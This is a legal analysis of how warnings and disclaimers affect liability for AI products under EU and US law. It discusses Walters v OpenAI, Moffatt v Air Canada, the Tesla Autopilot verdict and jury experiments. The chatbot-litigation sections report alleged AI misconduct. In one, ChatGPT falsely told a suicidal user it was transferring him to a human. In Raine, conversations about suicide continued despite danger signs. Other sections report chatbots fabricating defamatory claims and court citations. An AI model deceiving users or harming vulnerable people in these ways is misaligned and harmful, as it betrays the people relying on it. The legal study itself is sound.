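The doctrine doesn't fit the nodule software well. A doctor who prescribes a drug can discuss the side effects and let the patient decide, but a radiologist may never meet the patient, and neither of them chose the software. It is also unclear whether a company has warned the doctor if its manual stays with the hospital's technical staff.

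### The European Union's new rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. It covers software, including AI systems, whether people install it or use it online. A company that provides an AI system counts as a manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

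The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but an official correction, Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), changed it. The 1985 rules still cover older products. But if an update or an AI system's own learning substantially changes old software, the software counts as a new product from then on.

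Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. Under recital 31 in the preamble, a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, so a company can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects of a product". The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* shows that the Council, which represents national governments, proposed this clarification in June 2023.

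The same recital counts some misuse as foreseeable, including what a machine's user does after losing concentration. A court can therefore ask whether the nodule software is safe enough for tired radiologists who don't examine every unmarked scan carefully, even if the manual tells them to.

Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour after sale remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. A notice that "the system may behave unpredictably" would therefore probably be a weak defence.

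### What a warning can still do in Europe

Courts have to consider how a company presents its product, including the labels and instructions. People are entitled to expect less from software sold as a second look after a radiologist's reading than from software sold as a replacement for the radiologist. But advertising that promises "expert eyes that never get tired" could raise the level of safety the company has to deliver.

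Warnings also matter when the user is the person who gets hurt. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault, and ignoring a clear warning could be evidence of fault. But a third party's fault doesn't reduce what the company owes the victim. Suppose a car with a defective braking system hits a pedestrian while its driver is reading messages, and both are hurt. A court might reduce the driver's compensation because he ignored the instruction to watch the road. The pedestrian can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which can then try to recover part of it from the driver under national law.

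Disclosure can even weaken a company's defence. In most cases, a manufacturer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A company that described the weakness in its own manual can hardly argue this. A disclaimer doesn't help, because a contract can't limit the company's liability to the injured person.

The rules leave out much of the harm that AI can cause. Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

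- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work;
- loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work.

Someone unfairly rejected by a hiring tool has to rely on another law. Free open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity. Information, such as the text of an e-book, is not a product. This leaves some doubt about chatbots, because the software is a product but a court might treat a wrong answer as information.

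EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the rules into national law, and they may not make them stricter or weaker unless the Directive allows it. In Germany, a bill to replace the country's 1989 act had its first reading in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in March 2026. A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026) gives 9 December as the planned start date, but the bill was still in parliament in June, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* (2026). Delays matter because an injured person normally can't enforce a directive against a private company until the country has passed its own law.

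### Evidence that emerges after the harm

Users learn from upfront disclosure how to avoid an accident. A court needs different information, such as how the software performed on similar scans in testing, who knew about the results and whether anyone proposed a fix. In the tyre case, the label described the danger well, but users could not have learned from it that a safer bead existed. Martinez's expert showed that one did, using a competitor's 1955 patent application and internal industry records. One of those records was a 1976 B.F. Goodrich test request, whose stated purpose was to produce evidence for lawsuits over broken beads.

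Under Article 9 of the Directive, injured people in Europe who present enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose such records and other relevant evidence. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present complicated technical evidence in an understandable form.

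If the company doesn't comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect in three other situations:

- The injured person shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.
- Technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, and the injured person shows that one is likely. Someone suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how it works to establish this difficulty.

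The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions. The one about safety rules could make upfront disclosure matter more to liability. Once Article 13 of the AI Act applies to the nodule software in 2028, a company that leaves a known weakness out of its instructions may be breaking a mandatory safety rule. A court could then presume that the software is defective. Complete instructions do not create a matching presumption that the software is safe.

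### The best legal case for warnings

Warnings carry the most legal weight when nobody can remove the danger without ruining the product. Nichols cites the legal scholar David Owen, who concluded that the 1965 comment was meant only for such products, for example whiskey and medicines. Under the 1998 Restatement, adequate warnings are still normally enough if there is no reasonable way to design out a risk. That seems fair to a company whose software finds more cancers than radiologists working alone, but inevitably misses some.

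Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University who also wrote the defence of the presumption about warnings, developed this idea into a proposal for fully self-driving cars in 2017. A fleet of such cars shares one operating system, which is in effect a single driver, so he argues that courts can judge it by the safety record of the whole fleet instead of examining every crash in detail. NYU Law's *Rules of the Road* explains that a manufacturer could avoid liability if fleet data showed its cars were at least twice as safe as conventional ones.

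Geistfeld would also require the manufacturer to warn buyers about the crashes that remain, by disclosing what it costs to insure the car for a year. Insurers would calculate the premium from the fleet's data. A buyer could then compare a self-driving car that cost $600 a year to insure with an ordinary car that cost $1,200 (invented figures). Two federal regulations, one on testing and one on disclosure, would make the duties uniform nationwide. The manufacturer would still be liable for programming errors, faulty hardware and, with some limits, hacking.

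A premium is a much better disclosure than most of those on AI products. Like a restaurant grade, it is a single figure that buyers can compare, and it comes from someone other than the seller. Passengers don't have to remember it or supervise anything.

However, Geistfeld's proposal relies mostly on the testing. A fleet could be twice as safe as human drivers and still have a fault that a cheap change would remove, which could be a design defect under the usual test. Pedestrians would share the risk without seeing a premium, though Geistfeld would hold manufacturers liable for designs that protect customers by putting bystanders at greater risk. The proposal also doesn't cover cars that need a driver's supervision. Their safety depends on how well people pay attention, so tests of the software alone wouldn't establish it.

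### One missed cancer in both systems

In the earlier example, the software missed a cancer on a blurred scan. The warning about blur never reached the radiologist, and the company could have added an automatic check cheaply. Suppose she trusted the unmarked scan at the end of a long shift, and eight months later the patient has advanced cancer and losses of 400,000 dollars or euros.

In the United States, the patient would argue that the blur check was a reasonable alternative design, and the company would cite its warning as one reason the software was safe enough. But the Restatement has a separate section on prescription drugs and devices, which protects a design as long as reasonable doctors would choose it for some class of patients. Because the software is useful for patients with clear scans, a court that applied this section would probably reject her design claim without weighing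 these arguments, though not all courts follow the section. She could also claim that the company failed to warn the radiologist, and she could sue the hospital for malpractice.

She did nothing wrong, so comparative fault wouldn't reduce her $400,000. But if the jury put 40% of the fault on the company and 60% on the hospital, in some states she could collect only $160,000 from the company and would need to get the other $240,000 from the hospital. In other states, she could collect the full amount from either one.

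In the EU, she could ask the court for the company's test results on blurred scans. The court could decide that the public is entitled to expect the software to check for blur, because the check is cheap and it is foreseeable that radiologists will be tired. If the court found that the software was defective and had caused her losses, she could claim all €400,000 from the company, however careless the hospital had been. In both systems, she would need to show that missing the nodule caused her losses, which could be difficult if the cancer was already advanced when she was scanned.

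The table shows how the company's position would probably change with the facts.

| Facts | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap fix available, clear warning | Liable for the design in many states, unless the rule for prescription devices protects it | Probably liable, since the warning doesn't cure the defect |
| No workable fix, clear warning | Probably not liable | Probably not liable, unless the software still falls short of the safety people can expect |
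| No workable fix, no warning | Liable if a warning would have changed what the doctor did, which some states presume | Probably liable if the missing information made the software less safe than people can expect |

Patients fare worst in the middle row. *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era* (Duffourc and Gerke, 2024) found that in both systems a patient may have nobody to claim from if a medical AI with untraceable reasoning causes harm while working as designed. The paper discusses a draft of the Directive. The final version's presumptions make a defect easier to prove, but they don't help a patient if the software was as safe as anyone could expect.

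## How have courts treated warnings in AI cases?

Courts have decided only a few AI cases in which a warning mattered, with mixed results. ChatGPT's disclaimers helped OpenAI win a defamation case in Georgia, but Tesla's instructions that drivers pay attention did not prevent a $243 million verdict against it in Florida. Most suits over chatbots and self-harm or medical advice are still at an early stage, and the claims on both sides are untested.

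### A journalist who knew better

In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group on whose board he sat. He first pasted in parts of the complaint, and the summary was accurate. Then he gave ChatGPT a link. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's account of the case, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open documents, but produced a summary after repeated attempts. This summary described an embezzlement suit and falsely named Mark Walters, a radio host, as the accused. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

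OpenAI's terms of use and other notices warned users such as Riehl that ChatGPT sometimes gets facts wrong, and he knew from experience that it could invent things. ChatGPT had also responded that it had no information about the period in which the suit began. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the story was false, and the ABA Journal reports that he never published it.

In May 2025, the Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds. It found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. It also found that Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, let alone evidence that met the stricter test for public figures. Finally, Walters had admitted that the output did him no damage.

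The court also treated the disclaimers as evidence that OpenAI had taken care. Walters argued that releasing a chatbot known to make things up was careless. The court replied that this reasoning would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however hard it had tried to prevent errors.

OpenAI would very probably have won without the disclaimers. Riehl knew the real lawsuit well enough to doubt the summary, and the admission about damages was enough to end the case. The court also relied on ChatGPT's replies about the link and the dates, which were much more specific than a standing notice. The ruling therefore doesn't establish what effect a general warning would have by itself.

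*Walters* could still have a large effect if other courts read it broadly. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, lawsuits of this kind have no future. That would hurt the people a chatbot makes false claims about, who don't see the disclaimer and can't make anyone heed it. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers as much weight, because as people come to trust AI more, courts may find it harder to assume that a reasonable user reads its output sceptically.

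### A customer who took the chatbot at its word

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. That day, while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In fact, the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Its bereavement travel page gave the correct rule, and the chatbot's reply linked to that page.

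Moffatt bought two tickets for about 1,630 Canadian dollars, applied for the reduction and didn't get it. An Air Canada employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also found that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't, and didn't have to check one against the other.

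The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada mentions no notice that the chatbot could be wrong, so it is not quite a ruling on warnings. The airline had only published the right answer elsewhere on its website. It also tried to rely on contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy. Moffatt had to show that it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot, so a clear notice to check the fare page first would have given Air Canada a better defence. A vague notice might not have helped much, since the page it sent people to would still have been on the same website.

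*Moffatt* differs from *Walters* mostly in what the user did. Riehl checked the chatbot's answer and lost nothing, while Moffatt paid for two flights after relying on a chatbot's answer.

### False claims about other people

Two later cases involve false statements that other readers may have believed. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for an AI Overview, the summary that appears above its search results. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that the summary wrongly described a publisher as running subscription scams. DW reports that two Munich publishers sued, and that the system had confused them with shady companies.

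Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can verify the summaries, according to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*. The Munich court rejected this argument, which is close to the reasoning that helped OpenAI in Georgia. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court found in its written reasons that the summaries were in Google's own words and contained claims found in none of the sources. It also worried that treating them like ordinary search results would leave victims without any legal remedy. The ruling is an interim injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal.

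The American case is at an earlier stage. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements by its AI tools, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. The Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case in July (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026), but its ruling gives little guidance on disclaimers. Google mentioned in a footnote that its AI tools come with a disclaimer, but it argued for dismissal on other grounds, such as whether anyone had received the statements. At this stage, a Delaware judge also has to accept the plaintiff's allegations and decide only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win.

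Starbuck may be in a stronger position than Walters. He alleges that one person who approached him believed a false claim about him. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, contrasts readers who may have been deceived with someone like Riehl, who knew about the errors. Starbuck also says he complained to Google repeatedly from December 2023. If he can prove that Google knew about particular falsehoods, a notice that errors are possible looks like a weak defence.

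### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Judges have been stricter with lawyers than the Canadian tribunal was with Moffatt. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer in New York used ChatGPT to research a brief, and it supplied six court decisions that didn't exist. He said he hadn't realised that it could make cases up, and had asked it whether one of them was real. The federal judge fined him, a colleague and their firm a total of $5,000, partly because they stood by the citations after the court had questioned them. The judge wrote that there was nothing improper about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

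In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were invented. The lawyer said he hadn't known that AI could invent quotations. The court said lawyers must read every case they cite, wherever the citation came from.

Knowing about the problem doesn't reliably prevent it either. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a lawyer at a large firm added citations from ChatGPT without checking them, although the firm had warned its staff about the risks of AI tools and restricted their use. A federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three of the firm's lawyers and removed them from the case because she had concluded that fines weren't an effective deterrent.

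These rulings are about what lawyers owe a court. Nobody had sued the AI company, so the judges didn't have to consider whether its notices were adequate or whether it shared the blame. The rulings do show that professionals can't escape a duty to check by blaming the tool. A radiologist has professional duties too, but checking is harder for her because she can't look up the right answer when she doubts a mark on a scan, the way a lawyer can find out in a minute whether a case exists.

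### A driver who looked for his phone

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

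Tesla had told drivers, in the manual and on the car's screen, to stay attentive and ready to take over. It blamed the crash on McGee, who had overridden the car's automatic speed control by keeping his foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's marketing undercut its instructions. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that their lead lawyer told the jury that even the name "Autopilot" was misleading. Before the trial, the judge had also discussed a 2016 promotional video. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* quotes the video's message that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons".

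In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla, a split that Claims Journal (2026) also reports.

| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for the victims, in total | about $129 million |
| McGee's 67% share | about $86 million |
| Tesla's 33% share | about $43 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total for Tesla to pay | about $243 million |

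Jurors seem to have taken the driver's duty seriously, since they assigned McGee twice Tesla's share of the fault. But punitive damages punish a company for its own conduct, so they weren't reduced in proportion to McGee's fault, and Tesla owed more in total than the full compensatory damages. The instructions may well have increased McGee's share, but the percentages don't show the jurors' reasoning, and jurors had also heard criticism of both the design and the warnings. The two victims were bystanders who hadn't agreed to any instructions.

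In a decision made public in February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending in the Eleventh Circuit, the region's federal appeals court. In July, the Chamber asked that court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. On the same day, another business-friendly group, the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), argued in *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

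Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has made arguments in the appeal that overlap with a failed state bill to limit liability for makers of driving systems. The bill died in committee in March but could return. Uthmeier has been much tougher on chatbots, for example by suing OpenAI.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Adam Raine was 16 when he took his own life in 2025, after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* includes claims for defective design and for failure to warn.

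OpenAI replied that the death resulted from Raine's "misuse" of ChatGPT. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) reports that the company cited terms of use that bar teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and prohibit users from bypassing its safeguards or using it for self-harm. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that the company also relied on a clause limiting its liability. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said Raine had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. According to an encyclopaedia entry on *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company also claimed that ChatGPT advised him more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources.

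All of this comes from court filings, and no court has yet decided whether the defence is a good one. The terms of use seem to be its weakest part, because hardly anyone reads them and a company that expressly bans the use of its product for self-harm can't easily call that use unforeseeable. The messages about crisis resources are a more serious argument, since the user would have seen them during the relevant conversations. But they also help the parents' case about design, because a jury might ask why the conversations continued after so many signs of danger.

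One of the suits filed in November 2025 alleges that a safety message was false. According to McGuireWoods (2025), Zane Shamblin's parents say ChatGPT told him it was handing him over to a human, but no human was there and the conversation continued. If they can prove this, the message may have been worse than no message.

A case against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, might have produced the first ruling on whether a standing reminder is an adequate warning. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. Character.AI displayed a notice above every chat telling users that everything the characters said was made up, The New York Times reported that year. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including failure to warn. The judge was "not prepared" at that point to treat the chatbot's output as speech,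 which would have given the company a constitutional defence. In January 2026, Character.AI settled with Garcia and several other families, so the court will not decide whether the notice was adequate. The settlement prevented a binding precedent, according to swspeech.pages.dev, a website that tracks such cases.

The number of suits is growing quickly. Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, counted seven new product-liability cases against OpenAI that month. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported in July that plaintiffs' lawyers expected the total to rise from about two dozen to at least 50. Failure to warn is a common claim. The complaint in *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026) makes it twice, once alleging carelessness and once under strict liability, which doesn't require proving carelessness.

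Rulings have been rarer and mostly procedural. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let a suit over a murder-suicide go ahead alongside a related case in state court. He did not rule on warnings. OpenAI has also asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That dispute is about alerting other people to a dangerous user, which a notice to the user can't do.

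### Medical advice and promises of safety

Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit in which a Florida pastor says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay medical care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death. They say ChatGPT had drawn up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

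Both suits accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. This charge may be partly intended to get around disclaimers. A notice that ChatGPT isn't a doctor is relevant to whether a patient should have trusted it, but it is a weaker defence against the charge that the company was doing a doctor's job. A court would still have to accept that software can practise medicine, and these are only allegations so far.

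State governments have focused on OpenAI's promises about its products. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. They also say it falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". If the states can prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that a disclaimer about possible mistakes corrected the impression. A state suing over false advertising may also not have to prove that a better warning would have prevented a particular injury.

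### Laws that limit what a notice can do

Some legislators have tried to settle in advance how far a notice protects a company from liability. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026 and says its duties are in addition to those in other laws. A company that shows every required reminder can therefore still face a claim that its chatbot was badly designed.

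Another California law, AB 316, took effect at the same time. It bars a company that developed or used an AI from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which is roughly what Air Canada tried. The company can still argue that the user was partly at fault, so a clear warning keeps some value. Since 2024, Utah has had a similar rule for breaches of its consumer-protection laws, which bars the defence that a generative AI made the offending statement.

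Two New York bills from 2025 would go further by preventing a company from escaping liability merely by telling users that they were dealing with a chatbot. S5668 covers chatbots that give misleading or harmful information, and S7263 covers chatbots that give advice only a licensed professional may give. Neither bill had become law by the start of 2026. If either were enacted, the word "merely" would leave courts some room to give weight to a more informative warning.

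### A pattern in four decisions

Apart from the sanctions on lawyers, only four of these cases have produced a decision on who is responsible for an AI's error or for a driver's reliance on the AI.

| Case | Kind of decision | Who had reason to be careful | Who suffered the harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters | Trial court's ruling | The journalist, after repeated warnings | Nobody, by Walters's own admission | OpenAI won |
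| Moffatt | Small-claims ruling | Nobody, on the evidence | The customer | Air Canada paid |
| Benavides | Jury verdict, under appeal | The driver, under Tesla's instructions | Two bystanders | Fault divided, with punitive damages for Tesla |
| Munich | Interim injunction | Search users, according to Google | Two publishers | Google must not repeat the claims |

The company won outright only in the case where the user disbelieved the output and nobody lost anything. In the Florida and Munich cases, the people harmed were in no position to heed a warning, and the companies were held liable despite arguing that users should be careful. This pattern fits general product law and seems fair, but four decisions are weak evidence. They come from three countries and apply different areas of law, and none is from an appeals court. The disclaimers in *Walters* and the instructions in *Benavides* were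 mostly general. None of these courts had to decide how to assign liability when a company tells a trained overseer exactly where its system fails, as the maker of the nodule software does with blurred scans, and the overseer still misses the error.

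## Do warnings shift blame onto users, and is that fair?

In experiments, people put far more of the blame for an accident on the user if the product came with a warning, even a poor one. That seems fair when the user could easily have avoided the accident. It is harder to defend when the maker could have prevented the harm more cheaply, or when the injured person never saw the warning.

### How much blame a warning moves

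The most direct measurements of whether warnings shift blame are fairly old. *Effects of Warnings on Responsibility Allocation* (Laughery, Laughery and colleagues, 1998) reports experiments in which psychology students read descriptions of accidents and divided 100% of the responsibility among the manufacturer, the retailer and the consumer. In one experiment, 71 students read about eight accidents each. Depending on the group, the products had no warning, a poor warning in plain and often vague text, or a good warning with colour, a picture and an explicit description of the danger. The table shows the consumer's share for some of the products.

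| Product | No warning | Poor warning | Good warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant cradle | 17% | 49% | 64% |
| Carpet cleaner | 14% | 77% | 75% |
| Trampoline | 57% | 87% | 87% |
| Average of all eight | 41% | 76% | 79% |

The manufacturer's average share of the blame fell from 50% with no warning to 20% with a poor warning and 15% with a good one. The difference between the poor and good warnings could be due to chance. If jurors behave similarly, a company can avoid most of the blame with a warning that does little to protect anyone.

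Laughery and colleagues suspected that the students had noticed only that a warning was there, not how good it was. So they showed 38 other students both versions side by side. These students assigned the consumer 83% of the blame with the good warning and 69% with the poor one. An injured person's lawyer would therefore do well to show the jury a better warning that the company could have written.

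Warnings moved less blame when the danger was obvious. In an experiment with 29 students, a warning raised the consumer's share of the blame from 43% to 92% for a fertiliser that caused an injury, but only from 93% to 98% for an axe. The nodule software's weakness on blurred scans is more like the fertiliser's danger, since users can't easily guess it. Disclosing it could therefore move a lot of blame to the radiologist, though these experiments didn't involve software or professionals.

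Real jurors would probably shift less blame than these students did. The students heard no lawyers, didn't discuss the cases, and mostly didn't know whether the manufacturer could have built a safer product. In the Tesla trial, jurors heard criticism of the car's design and put a third of the fault on the company.

### Blaming people who didn't read

When people judge a consumer who didn't read a contract, they make little allowance for its length. Wilkinson-Ryan (2014), in *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print*, told 100 people about Kevin, who activates a credit card without reading the contract and then has to pay a $5 fee for paying his bill online. Some participants were told the contract was 2 pages long, and others 15. About three quarters thought it reasonable to expect Kevin to read the 2-page contract, but only a third thought so for the 15-page one. Yet they blamed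 him about equally in both cases (5.5 and 5.3 on a seven-point scale), and more than 80% said he had consented to the fee.

Yet more than 90% of them thought the company should explain such fees in some other way, and most wanted to ban hidden fees altogether. People can apparently think a disclosure is unreasonable and still hold someone to it.

People are more inclined to think someone consented to unread terms when they know that harm followed. In a second experiment, Wilkinson-Ryan described Jill, who hadn't read that her car's warranty excluded vandalism. Participants agreed more strongly that she had consented to the exclusion if they also learned that someone had scratched her car (5.55 against 4.66 out of 7), although she had made the same decision in both versions. A similar story about home insurance gave a smaller, borderline difference. This matters for trials because jurors always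 know that something went wrong.

Observers may also overrate their own diligence. People in a third experiment estimated that they would read 65% of a three-page credit card contract, but that the average consumer would read 33%. Blaming someone for a lapse is easier if you think you would have avoided it.

Injured people can also blame themselves when the harm was disclosed. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2020) asked 100 people what they would do if a car dealer falsely promised them a loan without fees and then charged a fee with every payment. When the unread contract mentioned the fee, 73% would just pay and 10% would consider legal action, compared with 15% and 57% when it didn't.

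Many of these people would be giving up too easily. In another of the experiments, 84% of laypeople expected a court to make the customer pay, compared with 51% of students and alumni of Harvard and Yale law schools. Most people in both groups thought making the customer pay would be unfair.

This evidence all concerns contract terms and mostly small sums, and someone with a serious injury has a much better reason to see a lawyer. But Furth-Matzkin and Sommers cite an earlier study by Stolle and Slain in which consumers were reluctant to bring good claims if their contract had a legally doubtful disclaimer of liability for harm. So a disclaimer may save a company money even where the law makes it void. Wilkinson-Ryan (2017) found in *The Perverse Consequences of Disclosing Standard Terms* that disclosing harsh terms in advance didn't change people's choices but later led them to assume the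 terms were enforceable.

### When jurors judge a radiologist

Professionals who work with AI face a different problem, because jurors can compare their performance with the AI's. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one of the two cases, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers varied what they told participants about the AI.

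| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about any AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of the AI's "nothing found" results that are wrong. If an AI clears 1,000 scans and 10 of them show a bleed, the rate is 1%. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right, and that learning the error rates corrects this assumption and makes people more sympathetic to radiologists, including those who contradict the AI.

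Information about errors therefore reduced the blame on the user here, while a warning on a trampoline increased it, probably because of timing. A warning before the accident gives the user a chance to be careful, but an error rate presented in court mainly reminds jurors that mistakes happen. A patient's lawyer could try to present the error rate as a warning, by arguing that a radiologist who knew the software did badly on blurred scans should have looked harder. Bernstein and colleagues didn't test this argument. Their participants also judged only the radiologist, so the results don't show whether error rates move blame to the AI's maker.

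Blame also depends on how the radiologist uses the AI. In a follow-up by the same team, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. Among those told that the radiologist looked at the scan once, with the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient. The figure was 52.9% among those told that the radiologist first read the scan without the AI and then again with it. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions. An independent first reading is good evidence of care, but hospitals might also adopt the practice mainly because it looks good in court.

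Doctors also seem to gain some protection by agreeing with an AI. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy and asked 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors how reasonable her doctor's choice had been. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, Americans rated accepting the advice 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness and rejecting it 4.74. Both German groups also rated accepting it as more reasonable.

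Some of that penalty is for departing from standard care. But Americans also rated an unusual dose as more reasonable if the AI had recommended it than if the AI had advised against it (5.16 versus 4.74). German doctors made the same distinction, but German laypeople didn't. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, all three groups judged accepting and rejecting the advice about equally.

An overseer is supposed to reject bad advice, but these results give her a reason to follow the AI when she is unsure. If she overrules it and is wrong, there is a record that the AI gave her the right answer.

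### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, borrowed the term for cases in which people blame a human operator for the behaviour of an automated system that the operator barely controlled. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the nearest operator takes the blame and the technology's reputation survives. A company that wants a scapegoat can create a moral crumple zone, but observers can also create one without meaning to, because they find it natural to ask what the person in the driver's seat was doing.

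On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, video from inside the car showed the operator looking for an extended period towards where she had put her phone.

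Uber's system depended heavily on an attentive operator. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that the system first classified her as a vehicle, then changed the classification several times, and that it wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

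Uber had removed other protections. Streetsblog SF's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) reports that it had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking because it was incompatible with the self-driving system. The test programme had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety staff. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash. Arizona prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment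 and received three years' probation.

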